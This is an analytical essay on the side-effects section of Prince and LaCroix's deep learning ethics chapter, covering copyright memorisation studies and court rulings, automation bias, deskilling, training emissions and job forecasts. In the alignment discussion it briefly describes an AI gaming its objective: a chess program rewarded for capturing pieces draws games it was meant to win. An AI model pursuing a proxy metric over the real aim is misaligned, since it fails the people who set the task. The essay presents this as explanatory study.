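# Simon Prince and Travis LaCroix on automation, employment, the environment and the concentration of power

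## The chapter, its authors and the five side effects it lists

Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* is a university textbook on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which large neural networks learn from data. MIT Press published it in December 2023, and Prince also offers it as a free PDF. The first twenty chapters explain how such networks work. Prince wrote the last chapter, on ethics, with the philosopher Travis LaCroix, and the two also released it as a separate paper, LaCroix and Prince's *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023). Section 21.3, about two pages long, lists five side effects that the wide use of AI may have, meaning harms that follow from ordinary, well-meant use rather than deliberate misuse. They concern intellectual property, human judgement and skill, the environment, employment, and the concentration of power.

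Prince wrote *Understanding Deep Learning* for people new to the field. The early chapters require only introductory linear algebra, calculus and probability, so a second-year undergraduate in a quantitative subject can follow them. In an interview with his former employer, RBC Borealis, Prince said that he also had economists, biologists and climate scientists in mind. Many of these readers will go on to build or use deep learning systems. The chapter covers each side effect in two or three paragraphs at most, typically with one sentence and a citation for each claim.

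### Who wrote what

Prince is an honorary professor of computer science at the University of Bath. He has led research teams in universities and industry, and from 2019 to 2021 he was a research director at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute. LaCroix taught philosophy at Dalhousie University in Canada when they wrote the chapter, and is now an assistant professor at Durham University in England.

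Most of the chapter is LaCroix's work. Prince writes in the acknowledgments that his co-author did "the lion's share of the work". In an interview with RBC Borealis, Prince said that the idea of writing about ethics had intimidated him, but his editor encouraged him to expand on the subject. He said LaCroix "essentially" wrote the chapter, while he translated it for engineers and fitted it to the rest of the book. So it would be a mistake to read the five side effects as Prince's personal opinions, although he put his name to them.

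Prince writes without LaCroix in section 1.4, a short primer on ethics in the introduction. He lists five concerns there too: bias, the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions, weapons, the concentration of power, and existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. Only the concentration of power is also a heading in section 21.3. Section 1.4 mentions jobs in its paragraph on power and has half a sentence on the energy that training consumes. Chapter 21 barely touches on existential risk. The closest it comes is an exercise on the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Prince is also more willing than LaCroix to tell people what to do. He says that students whose course skips ethics should lobby their professor, and that employees should try to change a company whose values fall short, or leave it.

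The paper dates from June 2023. In the book's August 2024 text, section 21.3 is the same apart from trivial edits, but one of them wrongly changed the date of a study of who publishes AI research from 2020 to 2016. LaCroix and Prince's reference list gives that study the identifier of a different paper, from 2016, which probably explains the mistake. Prince released all 21 chapters again in February 2026, so mistakes in the 2024 text may have been corrected.

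### Delegation, misuse and what is left

LaCroix and Prince begin with value alignment, the task of making sure that the objectives of AI systems match those of humanity. Part of the difficulty is technical. Engineers train a network by adjusting it to minimise a loss function, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones they want. This number only approximates the real aim, so a network can do well on it without achieving the aim. If engineers reward a chess program for capturing pieces, for example, it may draw many games that they wanted it to win. Training can also fail when the loss function is right, for instance because the training data are unrepresentative. There is also the more basic question of whose values should count, which different cultures may answer differently.

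They then redescribe the problem as one of delegation. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose incentives may differ, as when a client hires a lawyer. LaCroix treats the human as the principal and the AI system as the agent, and problems can then arise in two ways. The objective may be misspecified, so that the system does something the person didn't want. Or information may be unequal, so that the person cannot tell what the system is doing or why. LaCroix and Prince treat biased algorithms as a problem of objectives and opaque ones as a problem of information. Their example of complete opacity is GPT-4, a commercial product whose workings outsiders do not know.

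Deliberate misuse comes next, with sections on face recognition, on weapons and political interference, on fraud, and on data privacy. When an authoritarian state uses face recognition to find protesters, the system may work perfectly, and the harm comes from the state's purpose in using it.

Section 21.3 covers what is left. Nobody need intend these harms, and LaCroix and Prince do not try to derive them from the delegation view either. Their five claims, with the kind of evidence they cite for each, are these:

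1. Companies train models on copyrighted works, and the models can reproduce parts of those works, as experiments on extracting training data and legal analyses indicate.
2. People may trust a machine's output because it seems objective (automation bias) and may lose skills that they hand over to machines, including moral ones (moral deskilling), a worry for which the support is philosophical and sociological argument.
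3. Training large networks takes a great deal of energy and so causes carbon emissions, for which there are published estimates covering a few individual models.
4. Automation may displace many workers, at least for a time, according to forecasts from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm.
5. The rising cost of data and computing power favours large companies, so that wealth and power may gather in a few hands, and a count of research papers by type of institution points the same way.

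The chapter combines laboratory results, forecasts and philosophical argument. LaCroix and Prince remark that forecasting is difficult, but otherwise give little indication of how much confidence each claim deserves. A student would have to look up the citations to learn that several experiments support the claim about copied text and none support the claim about moral skills.

### Starting conversations, and the problem of cooperation

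The brevity fits LaCroix and Prince's stated aim, which is to express ideas and start conversations, not to give advice on how to be more ethical. They end the chapter with thirteen exercises in the same spirit. In one, they ask how intellectual property law should change to cope with generative AI. In another, they ask readers to take a recent media claim about the future of AI and check, among other things, whether it is specific enough for anyone to know when it is wrong, which is also a fair test of the forecasts in section 21.3.

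Students and professionals may feel that their work is too remote from the real world, or too small a part of a large machine, to make a difference. LaCroix and Prince call this a mistake, because researchers often can choose their projects, their employers and how they communicate. The right choice is hard because responsible AI research is a collective action problem. The best outcomes depend on cooperation, but cooperating is not necessarily in any one person's interest.

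LaCroix and Prince leave the idea informal, but a standard game theory model makes it exact. Suppose that *n* laboratories each decide whether to take some precaution. A laboratory that takes it loses *c*, and every laboratory, including that one, gains *b*. If all take it, each has a net gain of *nb* − *c*. But a laboratory deciding alone compares only *b* with *c*, because it benefits from the others' precautions whatever it does. So whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, each laboratory does better by skipping the precaution, and all end up worse off than if everyone had taken it.

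Signing a voluntary code changes neither *b* nor *c*, which helps explain why LaCroix and Prince doubt the value of such codes. They cite a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found 84 documents containing principles for ethical AI, 88% of them from 2016 or later.

Yet the remedies LaCroix and Prince propose are largely voluntary too. They say researchers should communicate responsibly and not overstate what their systems can do. As a cautionary example, they cite a 2018 study whose title states that neural networks can detect sexual orientation from faces. "They cannot," LaCroix and Prince reply; the model seems to have picked up on grooming, presentation and lifestyle. They also say researchers should encourage diversity, through programmes at their institutions and by involving the communities that a technology affects. These suggestions are sensible, but someone who accepts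 the diagnosis would expect at least one measure that changes the incentives, such as a legal duty or a penalty, and the discussion of collective action includes none.

The diagnosis also suits some of the side effects better than others. An engineer can measure and publish the energy that a training run uses, but can do very little about who can afford the computers or whether an insurer replaces its clerks. LaCroix and Prince more or less concede this in their summary, where they accept that individual computer scientists do not control every ethical issue. They insist only that researchers keep some responsibility for considering how others might misuse what they create, and for reducing that danger where they can.

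### Four closing points

The chapter ends with four takeaways. The first is that machine learning research cannot avoid ethics. Researchers could once work on fundamentals in a controlled laboratory setting, but LaCroix and Prince think this luxury is dwindling because commercial uses are so lucrative and industry funds so much academic work.

Even purely technical decisions can involve value judgements. The argument for this comes from the philosophy of science. Training data cover only a tiny proportion of the inputs a model could receive, so any of its outputs may be wrong, however much data it was trained on. Anyone who acts on a prediction therefore has to decide that wrongly accepting it would be less harmful than wrongly rejecting it, which is a value judgement. The argument matters for the list of side effects because automation bias, as LaCroix and Prince define it, starts from the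 belief that a model's output is objective.

They also ask researchers to question the structures in which AI work takes place. Much effort goes into making algorithms fair, but existing social and political arrangements may make a fair result impossible.

The point most relevant to section 21.3 is that social and ethical problems do not necessarily require technical solutions. LaCroix and Prince mostly follow this principle in their list. They suggest new social programmes for workers who lose their jobs, and they expect governments and courts to settle copyright questions. Their treatment of power fits this principle less well. They report calls to "democratize" AI by using open-source software and easier tools to let everyone create such systems, which is largely a technical remedy for a complaint about the distribution of wealth. They are aware of the doubts about democratising AI, since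 an exercise refers readers to a paper by Johannes Himmelreich that opposes it.

### LaCroix's book of 2025 and its reception

LaCroix has since turned the delegation view into a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025). In an interview with Durham University, he explained that he had developed a course on computing and society at Dalhousie and could not find a suitable book for it. He said he thinks the problem is urgent because "a small handful of actors" with massive power in society develop and deploy AI, not because of hypothetical superintelligent machines, which he covers in an appendix. Prince, by contrast, worries about both in section 1.4. LaCroix adds that the risk of misalignment grows with the scale of AI systems, as a counterpart to the common belief in the field that larger models perform better.

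LaCroix's main change to the theory is to add principals as a third source of misalignment, alongside objectives and information. Several people may have a stake in the same system, and they may want different things or have access to different information. His 2025 chapter on principals has subsections on copyright, on energy and the environment, and on differences in power. It treats these as alignment problems, whereas he and Prince had listed them in 2023 as side effects outside the scheme. LaCroix also adds regulation to the earlier remedies of participatory research and democratic engagement, and regulation is the kind of measure that a collective action problem seems to call for.

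In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, Rune Nyrup (2026), a philosopher of science who teaches ethics to computer science students, warmly recommends LaCroix's book as an overview. Nyrup praises its clear account of the technology but finds that many of its original arguments remain sketches, as one would expect when the chapter on principals covers a dozen topics in twenty pages. Nyrup is "fully on board" with the part of the theory about objectives, because it replaces loose talk of aligned values with a well-defined class of problems. Nyrup is less persuaded by the part about information, because human agents usually know more about their own conduct than their principals do, whereas an AI system may have no information about its own behaviour at all.

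Nyrup's most serious objection concerns the treatment of people who have no contact with the technology. One example is a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Nyrup calls this a grave injustice but doubts that it makes sense to describe it as a problem of delegating tasks, because a core part of the injustice is that the child was not involved in the delegation. The same doubt applies to copyright infringement and environmental damage. Nyrup would reserve the term "value alignment" for misspecified objectives and treat those as one part of a broader class of delegation problems.

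The objection looks sound, and it supports the earlier, looser arrangement. An illustrator whose pictures end up in a training set, or a clerk whose employer buys software to do the clerk's job, may have delegated nothing to anyone, and the software may do exactly what its owner asked. In 2023 LaCroix and Prince could list such harms without first showing that a machine had failed its principal.

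## Experiments and court rulings on copied works, over-trust in machines and lost skills

LaCroix and Prince begin their list with intellectual property, saying that a language model may continue an excerpt from a copyrighted work word for word and that image generators can reproduce pictures from their training data. They add that training may violate creators' moral rights, which are the rights to receive credit and to object to distortion of their work. This could happen even where training counts as fair use, the US rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. In 2023 they left open whether anyone can own what a model produces, and whether it is legal or right to train a model on one artist's work to imitate that artist's style.

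### How researchers test for memorisation

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To test whether a model has memorised a passage known to be in its training data, researchers give it the first part as a prompt and check whether it produces the rest exactly. The match has to be long, because any competent model can finish a stock phrase without having memorised the passage.

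For text, LaCroix and Prince rely on *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), in which Carlini, Lee and colleagues counted a passage as copied only if 50 tokens matched. They tested four models from the GPT-Neo family, with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). The models' training text was public, so the researchers could compare outputs with the originals. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages reproduced. Models also reproduced more passages when the training data repeated them or the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

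As a check, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so lucky guesses explain only a small part of the result. The percentages are high partly because the team chose many passages that occurred often in the training data. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the training data as a whole.

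Images have no opening passage to continue, so they need a different test. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected the model of reproducing a training image and compared the picture with the original. They found 94 near-copies by a strict measure of distance between pixels, and 109 when they also judged by eye. The larger count is roughly one for every 3,200 captions, in a sample chosen to make copying likely. About 35% of the extracted images carried an explicit notice restricting their reuse. Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images the team tried.

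These experiments justify the word "can" in LaCroix and Prince's claim. They are much less useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a model contains a particular novel, which is what a court would ask. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download, moving a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At every position they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability *p* that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

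*p* = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would have a *p* of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one expected success in a thousand attempts. They also ran the test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

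The results vary widely from book to book. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a *p* of at least 50% covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with a *p* of at least 1% covered 91%. Starting from the book's first few words, the researchers got the model to write out nearly the whole text. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4% in every model. Llama reproduced about 0.6% of the passages sampled from the pirated collection that contained both books. A defendant could truthfully cite that average while distributing an almost complete copy of a famous novel. But the variation also weakens the case of plaintiffs who sue on behalf of all authors, since most authors, unlike J. K. Rowling, cannot show that a model can reproduce nearly all of their book.

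Litigants now quickly take up such figures, some of which are weaker than they look. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises the study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after some additional training. That study counted any run of five matching words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, about 37 words. It also used prompts with detailed summaries of the missing text, which may have leaked its wording, and pooled 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine, but thinks the headline figure, which prospective plaintiffs had already been in touch hoping to cite, is invalid.

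Cooper also points out that memorisation is separate from market substitution, which concerns whether people could use a copy instead of buying the original. Much of the American litigation depends on effects on the market.

### Training and fair use in American courts

Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but largely because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm to their book sales. Chhabria thought that competition from large numbers of machine-written books could often do enough harm to make training unlawful. Alsup had compared that complaint to objecting that schools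 teach children to write well. This disagreement about competition is probably the main crux of the American cases, and more memorisation experiments would not resolve it, because a model that never copied a sentence could still fill the market with competing romances.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says the settlement was approved in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That description goes too far, since Alsup had ruled for Anthropic on training itself. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review that part of the ruling.

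The first appeal to produce a decision concerned a different kind of system, a search engine for lawyers that Ross Intelligence had trained on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. In February 2025 the trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of them, as the ABA Journal reported, and rejected its fair use defence. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with their owner.

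Both camps interpreted the ruling in line with their own interests. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group, argued that it should worry the makers of generative AI. Authors Alliance objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to a text when its idea can be expressed in very few ways. But the facts differ from those of the chatbot cases because, as Jahner (2026) explained in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Ross's system generated no text and competed more directly with the source of its training data. A novelist suing OpenAI would have to argue for a less direct kind of competition.

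In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) reported that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use and cases were still pending. LaCroix and Prince were right to leave the question open.

### Copies inside models, moral rights and authorship

European courts have dealt more directly with whether a model contains copies. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court held that the memorised lyrics in the model were themselves reproductions, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs,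 because the model did not store them. Getty had by then dropped its claim about training.

These first-instance rulings applied different statutes to different evidence, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But the Munich court's factual view of memorisation fits the experiments better. Nasr and colleagues had extracted near-copies of more than a hundred images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, so it is safer to say that such a model stores very few of its training images than that it stores none.

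These cases have so far given little support to the point about moral rights. US law gives such rights only to the makers of certain works of visual art, so fair use disputes rarely involve them. The Munich court considered a related complaint, that ChatGPT had attributed garbled lyrics to the songwriters, and rejected it. The claim that training could be fair use and still wrong an author remains plausible as an ethical claim, not an established legal one.

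Courts have been clearer about ownership. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author for US copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office had said in January 2025 that a prompt alone normally gives a person too little control to count as the author. A person can still claim copyright in what they add, select or arrange. LaCroix and Prince also asked about patents, but that question was less open than they suggested, because a US appeals court had already ruled in 2022, in another of Thaler's cases, that an inventor must be human.

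Copyright has never protected a style as such, so someone who paints like a living illustrator does not infringe it. Training a model on that illustrator's pictures does involve copying them, which again raises the issues of fair use and lost sales. LaCroix and Prince asked whether the practice was morally acceptable as well as whether it was legal, and courts will not settle the moral question. Their exercise on the creative industries, Problem 21.9, is a good place to keep the two questions apart. An illustrator might lose commissions to a lawful imitation, while a duty to license every picture would favour the companies that can afford to pay.

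### Two meanings of automation bias

In Section 21.3, LaCroix and Prince trace automation bias, or over-trust in machines, to a belief that machines are objective. They worry that this bias leads people to rank quantitative methods above qualitative ones.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term more broadly and define it by behaviour. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. These participants made errors by following the aid's wrong recommendations even when other instruments contradicted them, and by missing events that it failed to report. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

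People can make these errors without believing that a machine is objective. A tired doctor may have learned that the software is usually right and that checking takes ten minutes. Teaching philosophy might help if the cause is a mistaken belief about objectivity, but if the cause is a shortage of time, the hospital needs to give people time to check, or software that makes checking easier.

A small randomised trial suggests that training alone is not enough to prevent over-trust in AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The comparison group saw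 correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. The trial did not measure how either group would have done without AI.

### From lost craft to lost moral skill

The term "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers split skilled crafts into simple tasks and kept the planning for management, which made workers cheaper and easier to control. LaCroix and Prince use the word for skills that automation makes redundant or less valued. Their example is memory, which may weaken when people rely on their devices instead of remembering things themselves.

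LaCroix and Prince then follow the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who extended the idea to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Drawing on Aristotle, Vallor argues that people learn to judge well by practising, much as a carpenter learns to plane wood. If machines take over the decisions that give people this practice, the ability may weaken or never develop. In LaCroix and Prince's two examples, automated weapons may dehumanise war's victims, and robots that look after children, patients or old people may reduce our ability to care for one another.

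This is an argument by analogy, and they cite no measurements for it. The analogy is also weak because Braverman was mainly describing what jobs demand and who controls them, and a job can come to need less skill without the person doing it losing any. Vallor's claim is about people's abilities, and it depends mostly on the premise about practice. That premise is plausible but may not hold everywhere. For example, a daughter who no longer has to lift her father out of bed may have more patience for talking to him. Vallor allows for "upskilling" too, in her own title.

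There is now some evidence that using AI may weaken technical skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study is observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and a fall of six percentage points within months is worth taking seriously.

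In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin describe their randomised experiment, in which 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The experiment concerns learning a new skill, unlike the Polish study, which is about keeping an existing one.

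Moral conduct is harder to test, but Köbis and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Across 13 studies, more than 8,000 participants did tasks such as reporting die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were when they could instead set a machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Vague instructions seem to let people profit from a lie without telling it. The effect is large and directly concerns ethics, but it appears at the moment of delegation. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether people who delegate for a year become less honest when they act alone, as moral deskilling would predict.

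### Better results with weaker unaided skill

The best evidence on the other side comes from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results count against using the chapter's warning as a reason to keep AI out of hospitals, since the standard reading missed more cancers.

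The Swedish and Polish results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The Swedish trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists who did not have it, while the Polish study measured how doctors who had grown used to AI performed without it. AI may improve doctors' performance while they use it and still weaken their ability to work without it.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the phone dies. Let *b* be the detection rate before AI, *a* the rate with AI, and *u* the rate when doctors who are used to AI work without it. If AI is unavailable in a fraction *f* of cases, overall detection improves when

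(1 − *f*)(*a* − *b*) > *f*(*b* − *u*).

If AI raises detection from 74% to 80%, but unaided detection falls from 74% to 68%, patients as a group gain as long as AI is available more than half the time. The case for using a reliable system therefore looks strong, even if the deskilling is real.

However, the formula assumes that doctors reached *b* before the software arrived, and a radiologist who trains with AI from the first day may never reach it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results make this a reasonable worry. To address it, a hospital could have trainees read some scans alone before they see the software's output.

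## Estimates and forecasts of carbon emissions and job losses

LaCroix and Prince rely on a few figures from other people's work for the environment and employment. They write that training a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 213 million parameters emitted around 284 tonnes of CO2. They add that estimates for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, are similar, and that "we know nothing" about the environmental impact of proprietary models. The 284-tonne figure is too high by a factor of more than 3,000.

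### From chip hours to tonnes of carbon

Estimating the emissions of a training run takes two steps:

energy = hardware power × hours × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

The overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Most of the electricity that doesn't go to the computers is used for cooling. Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas that power stations emit per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Researchers express it in CO2 equivalent, the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming as the gases emitted.

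LaCroix and Prince took their figure from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum. Eight graphics chips and their host computer drew about 1.5 kilowatts for 84 hours to train the transformer once. Multiplying by 1.58 to account for overhead gives 201 kWh. At the US average of 0.433 kg per kWh, that produces 87 kg of emissions, as much as the average person causes in about six days.

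The 284 tonnes figure is in the next row of the same table and is for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs to find a good one. Strubell and colleagues gave the search time as 274,120 hours on the same eight chips and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. The row is labelled "w/ neural architecture search" and is directly under the row for the 213-million-parameter model, so it is easy to misread.

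The number was far too high even as an estimate of the search. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues could correct it from the records because most of them worked at Google, which had run the search. The search ran on 200 of Google's own chips for 6.8 days and emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. Strubell's team had assumed that Google tested the designs on full-size tasks, but Google used a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best designs. That accounts for a factor of about 19, and Google's efficient chips and data centre account for most of the rest. Google has an obvious interest in a low figure, but outsiders could hardly have known about the stand-in task. Patterson and colleagues also complained that the press had presented the emissions from the search as those from training one model, a mistake LaCroix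 and Prince also made two years later.

### Why a model 800 times larger could emit less

The BLOOM estimate comes from *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023), which LaCroix and Prince cite in its 2022 version. Training took 1,082,990 chip-hours at 400 watts per chip, or 433,196 kWh. The computers were in France, where the grid emitted only 0.057 kg per kWh, so this electricity produced 24.7 tonnes of emissions. Adding emissions from the cluster's idle power (14.6 tonnes) and a share of those from making the equipment (11.2 tonnes) brings the total to 50.5 tonnes.

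| Run | Energy (MWh) | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213-million-parameter transformer, trained once | 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.087 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, 2019 estimate | 656 | 0.433 | 284 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Same search, recalculated | 7.5 | 0.431 | 3.2 | Patterson and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 0.429 | 552 | Patterson and colleagues |
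| BLOOM, without idle power or manufacturing | 433 | 0.057 | 24.7 | Luccioni and colleagues |

The emissions estimates that LaCroix and Prince call similar differ by a factor of 6 to 12. The energy figures are similar, but only because the 2019 estimate was so inflated. BLOOM would have emitted about 188 tonnes if it had been trained on the American grid. An engineer may therefore cut emissions more by choosing where to train a model than by shrinking it.

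According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the BLOOM language model, the final training run caused about 37% of the project's computing emissions. Trial runs and evaluation caused the rest.

### What companies have disclosed

The claim that "we know nothing" about closed models was too strong even in 2023. OpenAI had supplied measurements for GPT-3, its closed 2020 model, and Patterson and colleagues used them for the estimate in the table.

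Since 2025 companies have also published figures for single queries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), but gave no method. Google's much more detailed paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 Wh and produces 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent, including the energy for idle machines and cooling. Counting only busy chips in the most efficient data centres, as in a typical benchmark test, would have given 0.10 Wh.

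Google's figure leaves out training, outside networks and users' own devices. Because it is a median, it is a poor guide to the long or complicated requests that use the most energy, and nobody can calculate a total from it without the number of prompts. The emissions figure credits Google for the clean electricity it buys, which lowers the carbon intensity of its electricity from 345 to 94 grams per kWh. Without that credit, the estimate would be about 0.09 grams per prompt, three times as much but still very little.

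Most emissions figures for training recent closed models are outside estimates, and they disagree. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 310 gigawatt-hours and emitted 154,000 tons of CO2. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tons. For GPT-4, the AI Index series gives 5,184 tons, as Outlook Business reported in *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American*, whereas *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives about 15,000. Outsiders therefore appear to know these emissions to within a factor of two or three.

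Secrecy also helps inaccurate estimates persist. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have become less open about their environmental impact, and that rough estimates have turned into misinformation when people repeat them out of context, as happened with the 284-tonne figure.

Both estimates for Grok 4 are more than a hundred times GPT-3's 552 tonnes. In 2022, Patterson and another team of mostly Google researchers predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that total training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted the most efficient methods. Emissions from individual training runs, at least, have risen instead.

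### Why use matters as well as training

Over a model's lifetime, the energy it takes is:

training energy + number of queries × energy per query

Dividing Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 by Google's figure for a prompt gives a rough estimate of 1.3 trillion prompts before use consumes more energy than training, or three and a half years at a billion prompts a day. A billion such prompts a day would use less than 0.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in Eco-Business's *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That is about 1.7% of the world's electricity, and the IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh by 2030.

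Short text questions therefore account for very little of the total. Much of the total has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also store files and stream films. But *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) holds that use outweighs training, because so many people now use AI, and notes that generating video takes far more energy than most other tasks. Software agents, which may call a model hundreds of times to finish one job, also increase energy use.

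Data centres that focus on AI used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though AI has become more efficient. According to the trade publication Enlit World, the IEA found that the energy needed per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The workload therefore probably grew at least fifteenfold, through more tasks or heavier ones. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people may use so much more of it that total resource use rises. Optimists about jobs hope that the same will happen with human labour.

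### The McKinsey forecasts

On employment, LaCroix and Prince begin with two forecasts from the McKinsey Global Institute. One is that AI may add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, mainly by replacing labour with machines. It comes from *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018), in which Jacques Bughin and colleagues simulated how companies might adopt AI. In their average simulation, about 70% of companies use at least one type of AI by 2030, and the world economy grows by an extra 1.2% a year. Replacing labour contributes about $9 trillion before costs, more than any other channel, so LaCroix and Prince's summary is fair. But the forecast is about output, and employment can rise or fall as output grows.

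The other forecast is that AI could displace between 10 and 800 million people by 2030, or up to 30% of the world's workforce. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), by James Manyika and colleagues, gives this range for all automation, including factory robots, so it is a mistake to attribute all of it to AI. Manyika and colleagues estimated what share of working hours machines could take over and converted the hours into full-time jobs. The low case assumes that employers adopt the technology slowly, for example because of its cost, low wages or regulation, while the high case assumes rapid adoption. The midpoint is about 400 million.

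LaCroix and Prince do not mention that Manyika and colleagues also estimated, in the same study, that rising incomes, ageing populations and investment could create demand for 555 to 890 million additional jobs. "Displaced" meant that people would have to find other work, which many of them might do.

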